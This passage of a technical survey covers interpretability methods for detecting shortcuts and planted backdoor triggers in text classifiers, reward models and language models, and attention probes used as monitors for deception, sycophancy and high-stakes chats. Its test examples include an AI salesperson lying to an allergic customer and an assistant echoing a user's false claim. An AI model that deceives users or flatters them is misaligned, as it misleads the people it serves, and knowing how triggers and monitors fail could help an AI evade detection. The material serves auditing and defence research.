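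In one study, 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some were warned that it might depend on a planted signal. For classifiers that did depend on one, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among people who also saw heatmaps, with or without the warning. Heatmaps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. The only group with a median of 2 had been warned and saw results from another technique, which measures how much a classifier depends on concepts that the user names.

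Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heatmaps may contain the necessary information even if people don't see it. They pointed out that the similarity measure is hard to interpret, since heatmaps of pure noise got a similarity of 0.996 in one of their examples. They instead trained a second classifier to tell from a heatmap whether the model behind it depended on a planted signal. For each signal, they trained 100 dependent and 100 clean models on images of simple shapes, and kept 30 of each for the final test.

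The second classifier was right about 80 percent of the time for a small square, 83 percent for a stripe and 72 percent for noise spread over the whole image, where guessing would give 50 percent. On images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the planted class, accuracy fell to between 59 and 69 percent. So even heatmaps of unaffected images contain some information about the shortcut. But the second classifier had learned to use this information from dozens of models with exactly the same shortcut, so the shortcut was unknown only in the sense that nobody had described it in words.

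Text is easier than images in one respect, because a person can name a highlighted exclamation mark, while a patch of colour on an X-ray may need interpretation. But texts have features that resemble an image's blurred background, such as length, style or word order. Most ordinary texts will also not contain a rare trigger, and an attribution cannot highlight the words "under a paper moon" in a review that does not contain them.

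### Agreement between methods is weak evidence

An experiment from October 2026 suggests that it is unsafe for an auditor without an answer key to compute several attributions and trust what they have in common. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, scored sparse autoencoder features instead of words. Each feature is a direction in a model's hidden states, and researchers can often describe it in words. They find these directions by training a second network to rebuild the hidden states from a few active features at a time.

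The model was GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, with 32,768 features in one of its middle layers. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes, small classifiers that read these features and predict the sentiment of the Stanford sentences, without changing GPT-2. One probe was a weighted sum and the other a small neural network. They kept 116 features that were active in at least 5 percent of the sentences and had some weight in the weighted-sum probe. They then used SHAP and two gradient methods to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's output.

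To test the scores, the researchers increased each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the difference between the next-word logits of "wonderful" and "awful" ("wonderful" minus "awful"). They checked whether features with larger scores had larger effects (importance) and whether each score had the same sign as its effect (direction).

For importance, the rank correlation between SHAP scores and measured effects was 0.26 with the simple probe and 0.28 with the neural network. For direction, the correlations were −0.05 and −0.16, neither reliably different from zero. The attribution methods agreed much better with one another in the neural network, with correlations from 0.42 to 0.80, but methods that share a mathematical basis can agree because they make the same mistake.

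The comparison puts the attributions at a disadvantage because they explain the probe, while the intervention measures what GPT-2 does. A feature can help the probe recognise sentiment even if GPT-2 does not use it to choose the next word, and no attribution of the probe could reveal that. The researchers chose this mismatch deliberately, because people who study such features usually want to learn about the language model. The low correlations therefore do not show that SHAP describes the probe badly.

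Xie and Al-Moubayed also ran a test with a partly known answer. In 100 pairs of sentences, they either deleted the one word that expressed sentiment or added a clause that expressed some. They then checked whether the features whose activity had changed got high scores, using a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. SHAP reached 0.79 for added sentiment but only 0.52 for deleted sentiment, although GPT-2's output moved in the expected direction in 77 percent of the deletions. They think that a deletion changes many features slightly, so none stands out.

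A feature can also receive a high score for helping to produce an output that another part of the model triggers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines a language model with a planted trigger that makes it continue a text in French. Features in the late layers can receive high attribution because they help the model produce French words, even when changing those features does not control the backdoor. An auditor who followed the highest scores would find the features that help write French but could miss the part of the model that responds to the trigger.

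## How are highlights on single texts turned into a list of triggering phrases?

An attribution explains a classifier's decision about one text. A triggering phrase should push the classifier the same way in many texts, so a single highlight is not enough to identify such a phrase.

Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients to find triggering phrases in a network that predicts the type of answer a question needs, such as a number, a date, or yes or no. Hand-written rules for this task use phrases such as "when" at the start of a question, which indicates a date. The attributions recovered one well-known rule, that "how many" indicates a number. They also suggested a new rule, because "total number" received credit in "what is the total number of points scored?" In "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?", the attributions exposed "charles" as a trigger for the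 yes/no type.

A person's name is a bad reason to expect a yes/no answer. But the paper shows only this one question for "charles" and gives no counts, so the highlight has several possible explanations. The training data may have contained many yes/no questions about people called Charles. The network may respond to any first name after "did", in which case a rule about "charles" is too narrow. The highlight could also be an error of the method or its baseline. To decide between these, we would need the attributions for other questions that contain "charles" and for questions with a different name in the same place.

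### Averaging over all occurrences

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, pooled attributions over a whole corpus to extract phrases from LSTMs. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and updates an internal memory after each word. Its logit for a class is therefore a sum of the changes that the words caused:

s = Σⱼ W · [o ⊙ (tanh(cⱼ) − tanh(cⱼ₋₁))].

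Here cⱼ is the memory after word j, W is the output layer's weights for that class, o is a filter that the network applies to its memory at the end, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The function tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Murdoch and Szlam take the exponential of each word's term and call it β. A word with no effect has a β of 1, and multiplying the βs of several words gives their combined effect.

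An LSTM can also forget what it has read, so a word may change the memory a lot without affecting the decision. A refined version of β accounts for how much of each word's contribution survives until the end of the text. The search for phrases then has three steps:

1. Collect candidates, which are runs of consecutive words whose βs all exceed 1.1 for some class.
2. Find every occurrence of each candidate in the corpus and multiply the βs of its words, once for each class.
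3. Average these products over all occurrences and divide the average for one class by the average for the other.

A result of 4 for "positive" means the phrase roughly multiplies the odds of a positive label by four. On Yelp reviews, the top phrases included "hidden gem" and "worst customer service ever".

Murdoch and Szlam tested the list by turning it into a classifier. It finds the first phrase in the sorted list that occurs in the text and returns that phrase's class. With the refined scores, this classifier was right on 86.5 percent of Yelp reviews, compared with 95.3 percent for the LSTM. A list based on gradients reached 65.0 percent. These figures measure agreement with the correct labels, not with the LSTM's decisions, so they are indirect evidence that the LSTM used the phrases.

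A phrase that pushes strongly in one direction on average can have no effect, or the opposite effect, in some contexts. For example, the phrase list classified a lukewarm review as positive because of "gets the job done", and a rave as negative because the reviewer called the film a gorgeous, mind-blowing "mess". The LSTM classified both correctly.

### Sampling new contexts

A long phrase may occur only once in a corpus, which leaves nothing to average. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, solved this by generating new contexts for the phrase. Their method, sampling and occlusion, works as follows:

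1. Keep the phrase and remove the neighbouring words, ten in their experiments.
2. Let a language model trained on the same corpus fill the gap with likely words, and repeat this 20 times.
3. For each version, compute the logit with the phrase and again with padding tokens in its place.
4. Average the differences.

As a formula, the score of phrase p over K sampled contexts is

φ(p) = (1/K) Σₖ [s(p in context k) − s(padding in context k)].

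If the word being scored is "very" in "the film is very interesting", the language model might produce "the film was very dull". A score that depended on "interesting" would then change or disappear when the scores are averaged.

Jin and colleagues compared the scores for single words with the coefficients of a classifier that only counts words, and the scores for phrases with sentiment ratings from human annotators. The table shows the correlations for BERT on the Stanford sentences.

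| Method | Words | Phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the phrase in its original text only | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Averaging over real occurrences | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.63 | 0.66 |

On Yelp reviews, averaging over real occurrences did slightly better for single words, with 0.73 against 0.70. It is weaker for long phrases because many of them occur only once, so the average is just the score from one text.

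Neither comparison measures faithfulness, because the word-counting classifier reflects patterns in the data and the human ratings reflect plausibility. The sampled contexts are also biased, because the language model generates words that suit the phrase. A phrase that mostly appears in glowing reviews will mostly get glowing contexts.

### Word pairs from attention links

Some cues combine words that are far apart, such as one word in each sentence of an MNLI pair. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, look for these by scoring the links between positions instead of the positions themselves. They apply integrated gradients to a layer's attention weights A, starting from a baseline in which no token attends to any other:

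Attr(A) = A ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂F(tA)/∂A dt.

In the toy classifier, this again gives αⱼsⱼ as each token's contribution. In BERT, Hao and colleagues found that links to the token that separates the two sentences had large weights but small attributions. In one pair that BERT labelled a contradiction, links between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other had the highest attributions.

Hao and colleagues computed these attribution scores for 3,000 texts and extracted the strongest links from each as patterns of fewer than five tokens. They ranked each pattern by the largest attribution it contained. A single text can therefore put a pattern at the top of the list, which helps find rare cues but can also rank flukes highly. They checked the top patterns by inserting them into other texts at the same relative positions.

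| Task and correct label | Inserted tokens | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, entailment | with, math | 82.9% | 0.8% |
| MNLI, neutral | floods, Iowa, ice, Florida | 82.0% | 34.8% |
| Stanford sentences, positive | nowhere | 92.8% | 55.0% |

For the Stanford sentences, they had excluded openly emotional words such as "disgust".

The most dramatic result is the hardest to interpret, because adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence of an entailment pair may mean that it no longer follows from the first. A classifier that then changes its answer may be right. The drop for "nowhere" is better evidence of a shortcut, since one stray word should not turn a favourable sentence into an unfavourable one. The effects depended on the order and position of the inserted words, so a useful list has to record where each pattern goes.

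### Grouping texts by their highlights

In all these lists, "3/10", "2 out of 10" and "4 stars" are separate phrases, although a classifier may use them as one cue. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, avoid this by grouping whole texts according to what the classifier highlights in them.

1. Compute an attribution for every token in every text. Ebert and colleagues use the gradient norm because it did best on BERT in the tests with planted shortcuts.
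2. Turn each text into a vector with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry is the token's highest attribution in that text, or zero if the token does not occur.
3. Keep the five largest entries, set the rest to zero, and scale the vector to length 1 so that texts are comparable.
4. Take the texts that received the same label from the classifier and divide them into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors around a chosen number of centres.
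5. For each cluster, list the tokens with the highest average entries.
6. To explain a puzzling decision, retrieve the text's nearest neighbours, meaning the texts with the most similar vectors.

For the toy review, the gradient norms of 0.45, 0.71 and 0.95 become 0.35 for "lovely", 0.56 for "acting" and 0.75 for "3/10", with zeros for all other tokens. A review that shares only a strongly highlighted "3/10" with this one will have a fairly similar vector.

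Ebert and colleagues tried this on 2,500 IMDb reviews that BERT had classified as negative, using five clusters. Four had top tokens such as "terrible", "awful" and "boring". The fifth had "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2", which led the researchers to the ratings written in the reviews. Using text patterns, they found ratings in 245 of the 2,500 reviews. The table compares the vectors from step 3 with several alternatives, describing for each the cluster with the highest share of reviews that contain a rating.

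| What the vector contains | Share of the cluster with a rating | Share of all 245 reviews in the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norms | 98% | 50% |
| Token embeddings weighted by gradient norms | 93% | 53% |
| Last hidden state of the classification token | 12% | 58% |
| Association between words and predicted labels | 12% | 19% |
| Integrated gradients | 13% | 16% |

Since 10 percent of the reviews contained a rating, a cluster with 12 or 13 percent is barely better than random. The poor result for integrated gradients shows that pooling doesn't correct for an attribution method that highlights the wrong words. The hidden state had separated planted shortcuts perfectly in an earlier test, where the shortcut always determined the label. It probably failed here because the last hidden state mainly encodes the decision, which was the same for every review.

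Even with the best vectors, half of the reviews that contained ratings fell outside the cluster. Most of these had at most one digit among their top five tokens. Either BERT relied on other words in those reviews, or the gradient norm failed to highlight the rating. Cluster size is therefore a poor estimate of how often the classifier uses a cue.

The same method exposed a flaw in a dataset of Wikipedia comments, which the classifier sorts into toxic and non-toxic. One tight cluster contained only comments that began with "redirect talk:", followed by a title. These software-generated comments made up almost 1 percent of the training data, but a classifier can't learn anything useful about toxic language from them. Counting words would not have revealed the pattern, because neither "redirect" nor "talk" was associated with the non-toxic label by itself.

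Nearest neighbours helped explain individual mistakes. The classifier had labelled the comment "fine with me . ck" toxic for no obvious reason. Its neighbours were toxic comments in which people had broken up swear words to disguise them, so that "ck" stood alone. Ebert and colleagues examined 28 puzzling mistakes of this kind. Using the neighbours, they found a possible reason for 22 of them with attribution vectors, 20 with word–label associations and only 6 with the hidden state. They judged the reasons themselves and concede that the difference between 22 and 20 may not be meaningful.

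These vectors ignore word order, position and length, so they cannot represent a cue such as "A before B". Vectors made from the hidden states of the highlighted words might keep some of this information and distinguish, for example, "3/10" as a rating from "part 3/10 of a wonderful series". Ebert and colleagues tested only the hidden state of the classification token.

### Ranking by effect or by frequency

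The order of the list depends on how we combine each phrase's effect with its frequency. Suppose an auditor computes attributions without signs for 20,000 film reviews and gets the invented numbers below. "Under a paper moon" is the planted trigger from the start of the report, and "aunt Hilda" is a harmless phrase that happened to score high in the only review that mentions her.

| Phrase | Reviews | Average score | Total score | Average change in the logit when inserted into 200 other reviews |
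|---|---|---|---|---|
| film | 12,000 | 0.05 | 600 | 0.0 |
| terrible | 400 | 1.2 | 480 | −1.1 |
| 3/10 | 100 | 2.5 | 250 | −2.3 |
| under a paper moon | 4 | 6.0 | 24 | +5.8 |
| aunt Hilda | 1 | 3.0 | 3 | 0.0 |

If the auditor ranks by total score, "film" comes first and the planted trigger fourth. Unsigned scores can't cancel out, so a word that appears in most reviews accumulates a large total from tiny noise in each one. Ranking by average score puts the trigger first and "film" last, but it also moves "aunt Hilda" up to second. In a real corpus, thousands of accidental phrases could rank above the trigger.

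A common remedy is to require a minimum number of occurrences, but a minimum of 20 removes the planted trigger along with "aunt Hilda". Inserting each phrase into other reviews works better because it gives the auditor as many observations as they want, even for a phrase that occurs only once. Each insertion requires a run of the classifier, so the auditor still needs a ranking to decide which phrases to try.

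Ebert and colleagues combined several of these ideas to find words that make their classifier predict "toxic". They averaged each token's vector entry over all toxic training comments, using zero wherever the token was absent. This ranks tokens in the same order as adding up their entries would. However, because each vector keeps only five tokens, a word like "film" would rarely be counted. They then dropped tokens that occurred fewer than 20 times and took the top ten.

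Inserting one of these ten words at a random position in a non-toxic comment raised the probability of "toxic" by an average of 41 percentage points, compared with 31 points for the ten words most strongly associated with the toxic label in the data. Replacing the words with the mask token in toxic comments lowered the probability by 34 points for the first list and 22 for the second. The words found by attribution therefore affected the classifier more than those found by plain word counts, but most of the words on both lists were insults and swear words, which are reasonable cues for toxicity.

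The researchers also inserted 13 words for social groups, such as "muslim" and "gay", because earlier work had found that such words can trigger toxicity classifiers. The average increase was only 6 points, but an average can hide a large effect from a single word, so an auditor should check each word separately.

Ravuru and Srivastava start from the data instead of the attributions. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. These programs can express combinations that a list of phrases cannot, such as "always" in one sentence with "never" in the other. For each pattern and label, Ravuru and Srivastava compute the odds ratio, the precision (the share of texts with the pattern that have the label) and the coverage (the share of texts with the label that contain the pattern).

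A pattern must pass a significance test on one part of the data, corrected for the number of patterns tested, and pass again on another part. Without the correction, an auditor who tests 100,000 harmless phrases at the 1 percent level should expect about 1,000 false alarms. Ravuru and Srivastava then rank the surviving patterns by a weighted average of the logarithm of the odds ratio, coverage and precision. Coverage favours common patterns, but if half of the 20,000 reviews in the example are positive, the planted trigger covers only 0.04 percent of the positive ones.

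These numbers describe only the data, so the next step tests the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava select texts that contain the pattern but whose correct label differs from the one it suggests, such as positive reviews with the word "terrible". If the classifier predicts "negative" more often for these than for texts without the pattern, it may be relying on the word. This check requires no edited texts, but positive reviews with "terrible" may be harder to classify for other reasons.

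### Sparse autoencoder features as an index

A word list splits the evidence for a cue among its different wordings. Suppose a classifier treats any request for a refund as a sign of a negative review. "Refund", "money back" and "reimburse" may each be too rare to rank highly. A sparse autoencoder feature that is active on all three would combine the evidence. An auditor can then use the features like a book's index to find the texts where a subject appears.

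Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) built SAEfarer, a tool of this kind, described in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They applied it to a BERT classifier that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. They trained an autoencoder with 6,144 features on the hidden states of one layer, allowing only 8 features to be active for each token.

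For every feature, the tool collects the articles in which at least one token activates it and counts their predicted and correct labels. The user can then rank the features by an outcome, such as how often BERT labels their articles "sports" or mistakes science articles for business news. One feature with a strong link to correct "sports" labels responds to game statistics, a cue that no single word captures.

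These rankings have the same problem as the average scores in the example. A feature that is active in only two articles, both misclassified, gets an error rate of 100 percent. The tool therefore shows each feature's error rate alongside how often the feature is active. A high error rate also doesn't show that the feature caused the errors, or even that BERT was wrong. In a trial with five doctoral students, some found articles where BERT's apparent mistake looked reasonable, but they could not rule out a wrong label because the tool showed only short excerpts.

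The students found the rankings helpful but had doubts about the features. Some features had no clear meaning. Others stayed inactive when a student pasted an excerpt that had previously activated them into the test box, because the activity had depended on words outside the excerpt. A feature's description, like a highlighted phrase, is therefore a hypothesis that needs testing.

### Word-bound, conceptual and contextual features

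How much a feature adds to a word list depends on what activates it. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) sort features into four types. They give GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, the passages in which a feature is most active, and it describes the pattern and chooses a type. The table gives the share of features in each type, from a check in which people and GPT-4o each sorted 100 features.

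| Type | What activates the feature | Example | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-bound | One word and its forms | "act", "acting", "acted" | 31% | 33% |
| Conceptual | Different words for one idea | "impose", "enforce" | 42% | 38% |
| Contextual | A role in the sentence or argument | Comparisons with "than", "compared" or "over" | 8% | 6% |
| Token-level or noise | Punctuation, numbers or fragments | Titles such as "Dr" and the full stop after them | 19% | 23% |

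The similar shares are encouraging, but they do not show how often people and GPT-4o chose the same type for the same feature.

Word-bound features add little to a word list beyond grouping the forms of a word. Conceptual features can reveal cues like the refund requests, and contextual features can reveal cues that depend on how a word is used. For example, the common word "over" would look harmless on a list even if a classifier relied on it whenever it introduced a comparison. An auditor should also check the token-level features, because they would probably include shortcuts such as an exclamation mark or the digits of a rating.

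Zeng and colleagues studied a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, rather than a classifier. Their autoencoder selects a layer for each token, whereas most learn from the hidden states of one layer. It uses the gradient times the hidden state to estimate which layer matters most for predicting the next token. About three quarters of the selections for both conceptual and contextual features came from the three shallowest layers considered, although one might expect features for concepts to come from deep layers and features for single words from shallow ones. An auditor therefore can't infer a feature's type from its layer and has to read the passages.

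### Unwanted cues in reward models

Researchers have begun to apply such features to reward models. A shortcut in a reward model is especially harmful because the language model being trained with it learns to produce whatever gets a high score. Ravuru and Srivastava applied the data-based part of their search to RewardBench2, a collection of preference data, and found patterns that correlate with the preferred response, though this does not show that any reward model uses them.

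*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with an autoencoder built in, so that developers can trace a score back to a few features. *SAFER* (2025) examines an existing reward model's features on preferred and rejected responses from a safety dataset, and keeps only those rated most relevant to safety. This helps explain the model's safety judgements, but it would discard a feature for bullet points even if that feature strongly affected the score.

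Comparing good responses with bad ones can also produce misleading features. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) compares 1,000 high-reward pieces of reasoning with 1,000 low-reward ones. The high-reward texts were longer, so a feature that is more active in them may respond to length, or to the presence of a finished solution, rather than to the quality of the reasoning.

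Even a feature that separates good responses from bad ones may have little effect on quality. Zeng and colleagues selected features that were more active in the preferred responses of a dialogue dataset and amplified them while the language model wrote. GPT-4o judged the new response better than the original in 62.5 percent of cases with their own autoencoder, but in only 26 percent with a standard one.

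*SteerRM* (2026) reduces confounding by creating pairs of responses that differ in format or style. It identifies the features that respond to this difference and suppresses them when the reward model runs, without retraining it. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes a similar approach to a classifier that predicts people's professions. It trains a probe to recognise an unwanted signal, uses the probe to find the features that carry that signal, and sets those features to zero before training a corrected classifier. Both methods require someone to name the unwanted cue in advance. A ranking like the one in SAEfarer does not, but the auditor then has to work out what each feature means and whether the classifier depends on it.

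## What do attention probes on language models attend to?

An attention probe is a small classifier that reads the hidden states of an unchanged model, as other probes do, but it also learns how much weight to give each position in the text. Developers can train one for any property they have labels for. Its attention weights feed directly into its output, as the toy classifier's do, so an auditor might hope to learn from them which words indicate the property.

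### One query on top of a finished model

The language model processes the text once, and the probe takes the hidden states h₁, …, hₙ from one layer. It has a learned query q and a learned value vector v, each as long as a hidden state. Its score is

s = Σⱼ αⱼ (v·hⱼ), with αⱼ = exp(q·hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q·hₖ).

The probe does the same arithmetic as the toy classifier, with v as the output layer. Training an ordinary attention classifier adjusts its hidden states along with its query, but training a probe adjusts only q and v, so the probe can use only what the language model already computes. A hidden state in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 entries, so q and v together add 16,384 learned numbers to the model's 70 billion parameters.

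Simpler probes fix the weights in advance. A mean probe gives every position the weight 1/n, and a last-token probe uses only v·hₙ. An attention probe matches the mean probe when q is zero, because all the weights are then equal. Training often starts at or near this point. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, starts with q at exactly zero, and *ReLope* (2026), which uses an attention probe to predict whether a model will answer correctly, starts with it close to zero. EleutherAI also adds a learned multiple of the position j to each attention score. If that multiple is large enough, nearly all the weight falls on the last token.

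### From benchmark to monitor

The attention probe first appeared as a stronger baseline for testing another method. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features make better probes than ordinary hidden states. The features did better on 2.2 percent of datasets when taken from the last token, and on 19.6 percent when collected from the whole text. But the ordinary probes still read only the last token. Adding attention probes to the comparison reduced the 19.6 percent to 8.7 percent, so much of the features' apparent advantage had come from reading more of the text.

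In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used the design to recognise conversations in which a chatbot's answer could have serious consequences. They trained six kinds of probe on layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. The attention probe did best on their development data, but only slightly better than the mean probe. The last-token probe did consistently badly, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

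They also published the attention score and the value of each token in two example texts. In the first, which the probe classified as high-stakes, "money" and "launder" scored high on both. In the second, which it classified as low-stakes, "jammer" had a high value, but "research" and "purposes" had the highest attention scores and lower values. A picture of the attention weights alone would have hidden "jammer", the word that pushed hardest towards the high-stakes label, just as it understates "3/10" in the toy review.

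### More heads, more spread

EleutherAI compared the designs using hidden states from three layers each of two small Google language models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. One group of datasets covered tasks such as classifying news, product reviews, banking questions and jailbreak prompts. The other came from *Neurons in a Haystack*, an earlier project on what individual neurons represent.

| Comparison | News, reviews and similar tasks | Neurons in a Haystack |
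|---|---|---|
| Mean or last token | Mean usually better | Last token usually better |
| One-head attention or mean | Mixed | Attention better |
| Eight-head attention or the stronger simple probe | Attention mostly better | No clear winner |

An attention probe with several heads has a query and a value vector for each head and adds up the results. Going from one head to two helped about as much as going from two to eight. EleutherAI concluded that attention probes mostly perform about as well as whichever simple probe suits the dataset. With an attention probe, the developer doesn't have to guess which simple probe that is.

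Some of these differences come from the training procedure. EleutherAI trained the attention probes with one optimisation method and the simple probes with another, and the mean probes did worse when trained with the attention probes' method. The attention probes' lack of advantage on *Neurons in a Haystack* also looks like a training problem, because an attention probe can represent a last-token probe and so should be able to match it.

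EleutherAI measured how widely the probes spread their attention by dividing the entropy of the weights, −Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ, by log n, the entropy of n equal weights. This ratio is 1 if every position gets the same weight and 0 if a single position gets all of it. The toy classifier's weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 have a ratio of 0.94, which is close to that of equal weights although one word gets half the total. In EleutherAI's probes, the ratio generally rose with the number of heads and varied a lot between datasets. The more accurate probes were therefore harder to interpret, because they had eight sets of weights instead of one and each set was more diffuse. For such a probe, it makes more sense to add up each token's contributions, αⱼ(v·hⱼ), over all the heads than to look at any one head's weights.

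### Gender words in biographies

EleutherAI also inspected the texts that scored highest on each one-head probe. On Bias in Bios, a dataset of short biographies labelled by occupation, the probe attended to gender-related words.

This suggests that the probe may use gender as a shortcut. Men and women are unevenly distributed across the occupations in the collection, so "she" helps predict whether a biography describes a nurse or a surgeon. A probe that relied on this word would do well on similar biographies, but it would misclassify male nurses and female surgeons more often than female nurses and male surgeons.

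But EleutherAI does not state which label the probe predicted, and the collection records both gender and occupation. The probe attended to the right words if the label was gender. We would still need the values to tell whether those words affected the score if it was occupation, because a word can receive a lot of weight and contribute nothing, like "acting" in the toy review. The texts with the highest scores may also be unusual, so they don't show how often the pattern occurs. Most importantly, EleutherAI does not report changing "she" to "he" and recomputing the score.

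As with the GPT-2 probes, such a test would examine only the probe and would not show whether Gemma itself uses gender when it writes about a person's job.

### A position can carry other words

Even a large contribution at the position of "she" does not prove that the word "she" mattered, because the probe receives only the hidden state there, which may carry information from earlier words. In the example from Luger and colleagues, the hidden state at "a" carried information about Zambia.

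*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which large language models answered questions followed by meaningless filler tokens. Without filler, the position where DeepSeek V3 produces its answer directed as much as 15.8 percent of its attention to the question. With filler, that share fell to 3 or 4 percent at the same layer, while the filler received 13 to 18 percent. The model still used the question indirectly, because the filler positions had attended to it and held intermediate results. Transplanting the stored contents of those positions showed that the answer depended on them.

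Bajwa and Poesio (2026) give more direct evidence for the same point in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to detect deception. In each of the 27 pairs of conversations in one test set, the assistant gives exactly the same answer both times. In one pair, an AI salesperson assures an allergic customer that a T-shirt contains no cotton. The instructions at the start make this claim true in one version and false in the other.

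The probes received only the hidden states of the answer, so they could not rely on differences in its wording. The attention probe still scored the deceptive answer above an honest one in 98.9 percent of possible comparisons. The decisive words were in the instructions, which the probe could not highlight, so any highlight on the answer would mark a position that information from the instructions had reached.

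Even when the wording differs, a sensible highlight can fit two explanations. Bajwa and Poesio also trained a probe to detect sycophancy, which here means the assistant agreeing with a false claim. In one example, the user places a city in the wrong country and the assistant repeats the error. The probe put 0.38 of its attention weight on the token where the assistant repeated the claim.

The hidden state there may record a conflict between the claim and the model's knowledge, or only that the assistant has echoed the user. An honest assistant also echoes a user who is right, and such replies made up 29 percent of the non-sycophantic training examples. Checking whether the probe can tell sycophantic agreement from honest agreement would help separate the two explanations, but Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they did not do this.

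### Editing the earlier words

In a model that reads from left to right, the hidden state at a highlighted position can depend only on the words up to that position. Editing those words can help show which ones affected the probe's score. In an invented example, an occupation probe gives "she" a weight of 0.6 in "After years on a ward, she moved to Leeds". To test the effect of "ward", we change it to "farm", run the language model again and recompute the probe's score for "nurse". For simplicity, we assume the attention weights stay the same.

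| Position | Weight | Value with "ward" | Contribution | Value with "farm" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ward / farm | 0.1 | +2 | +0.2 | −1 | −0.1 |
| she | 0.6 | +3 | +1.8 | −1 | −0.6 |
| all others | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | +2.0 | | −0.7 |

The score falls by 2.7, and 2.4 of that comes from the position of "she", even though that word was not changed. If changing "she" to "he" in the original sentence moved the score only from 2.0 to 1.9, we would conclude that the probe was using information about the ward at the position of "she". If instead only the second edit produced the large drop, we would conclude that the probe used gender, even though the original highlight would look the same.

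If the edits give a mixed answer, we can replace only the hidden state at "she" with one from another biography, which tests what that position contributes while the hidden states at other positions stay the same. We can also swap "she" and "he" in many biographies, because one sentence may be an exception.

McKenzie and colleagues' attention probe classified a harmless message as high-stakes when its writer mentioned collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors". When they removed "emergency", the probe classified the message as low-stakes. This edit shows that the word mattered in that message, regardless of where the attention weights fell, but not how often "emergency" causes false alarms. Some of the risk of such errors came from the training data. The first examples that GPT-4o wrote relied too much on particular words, so McKenzie and colleagues changed how they generated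 the data and filtered out texts that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor".

Edits can also remove whole passages. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that forecasts events from news articles in its prompt. They trained probes, including attention probes, to predict whether a forecast was correct, then removed articles and compared the change in the probe's output with the change in the forecast. The correlation was 0.57, compared with 0.22 for changes in the model's written reasoning. In this test, the probes were a better guide than the written reasoning to whether removing an article had affected the forecast.

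Another option is to train a probe from the start to locate the relevant tokens. The blog post *Try training token-level probes* describes probes that detect false statements in Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small language model. Probes trained on the mean or the last hidden state gave diffuse scores, and the highest-scoring token was often the same in the true and the false version of a sentence. The author then had another language model mark the exact tokens that made about 100 statements false and trained a probe on those labels. This probe mostly picked out the word that made a statement false, such as "London" in an answer about the capital of France, but it worked less well on other kinds of text.

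The labels make highlights sharper, but whoever writes them has to know beforehand which tokens should count. The method therefore suits an auditor who wants to locate a known kind of error better than one who is looking for an unknown trigger.

### Rare examples

Learned weights do not always beat fixed ones. The table shows the AUROC of three of Bajwa and Poesio's probes on data that differed from their training data. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

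| Test | Last token | Mean | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, identical answers | 0.818 | 0.974 | 0.989 |
| Deception, different answers | 0.554 | 0.706 | 0.657 |
| High-stakes conversations | 0.686 | 0.774 | 0.755 |
| Sycophancy about arithmetic | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.861 |

On high-stakes texts like those in training, the attention probe scored slightly higher than the mean probe, 0.996 to 0.993, but on real conversations it scored lower. The query may have learned to attend to parts of the text that were informative in short synthetic messages but less so in other texts.

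The query also needs enough relevant examples. The score changes with the query at the rate

∂s/∂q = Σⱼ αⱼ (sⱼ − s) hⱼ,

where sⱼ is the value v·hⱼ. If training starts with equal weights and one token in a 500-token response is informative, its term has a weight of only 1/500. If few responses contain such a token, the query gets little information about where to look.

This may help to explain a failure in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026), which tested probes for unsafe responses. The paper describes each hidden state by its angles to those of 600 reference texts, so that a probe trained on one model can work on another. With this representation, attention probes did much worse than mean probes. Unsafe responses were rare in the data, and giving them more weight in training helped substantially but did not close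 the gap, which was widest on long responses in one of the two datasets. Rarity alone cannot account for the failure, however, because attention probes did about as well as mean probes on ordinary hidden states.

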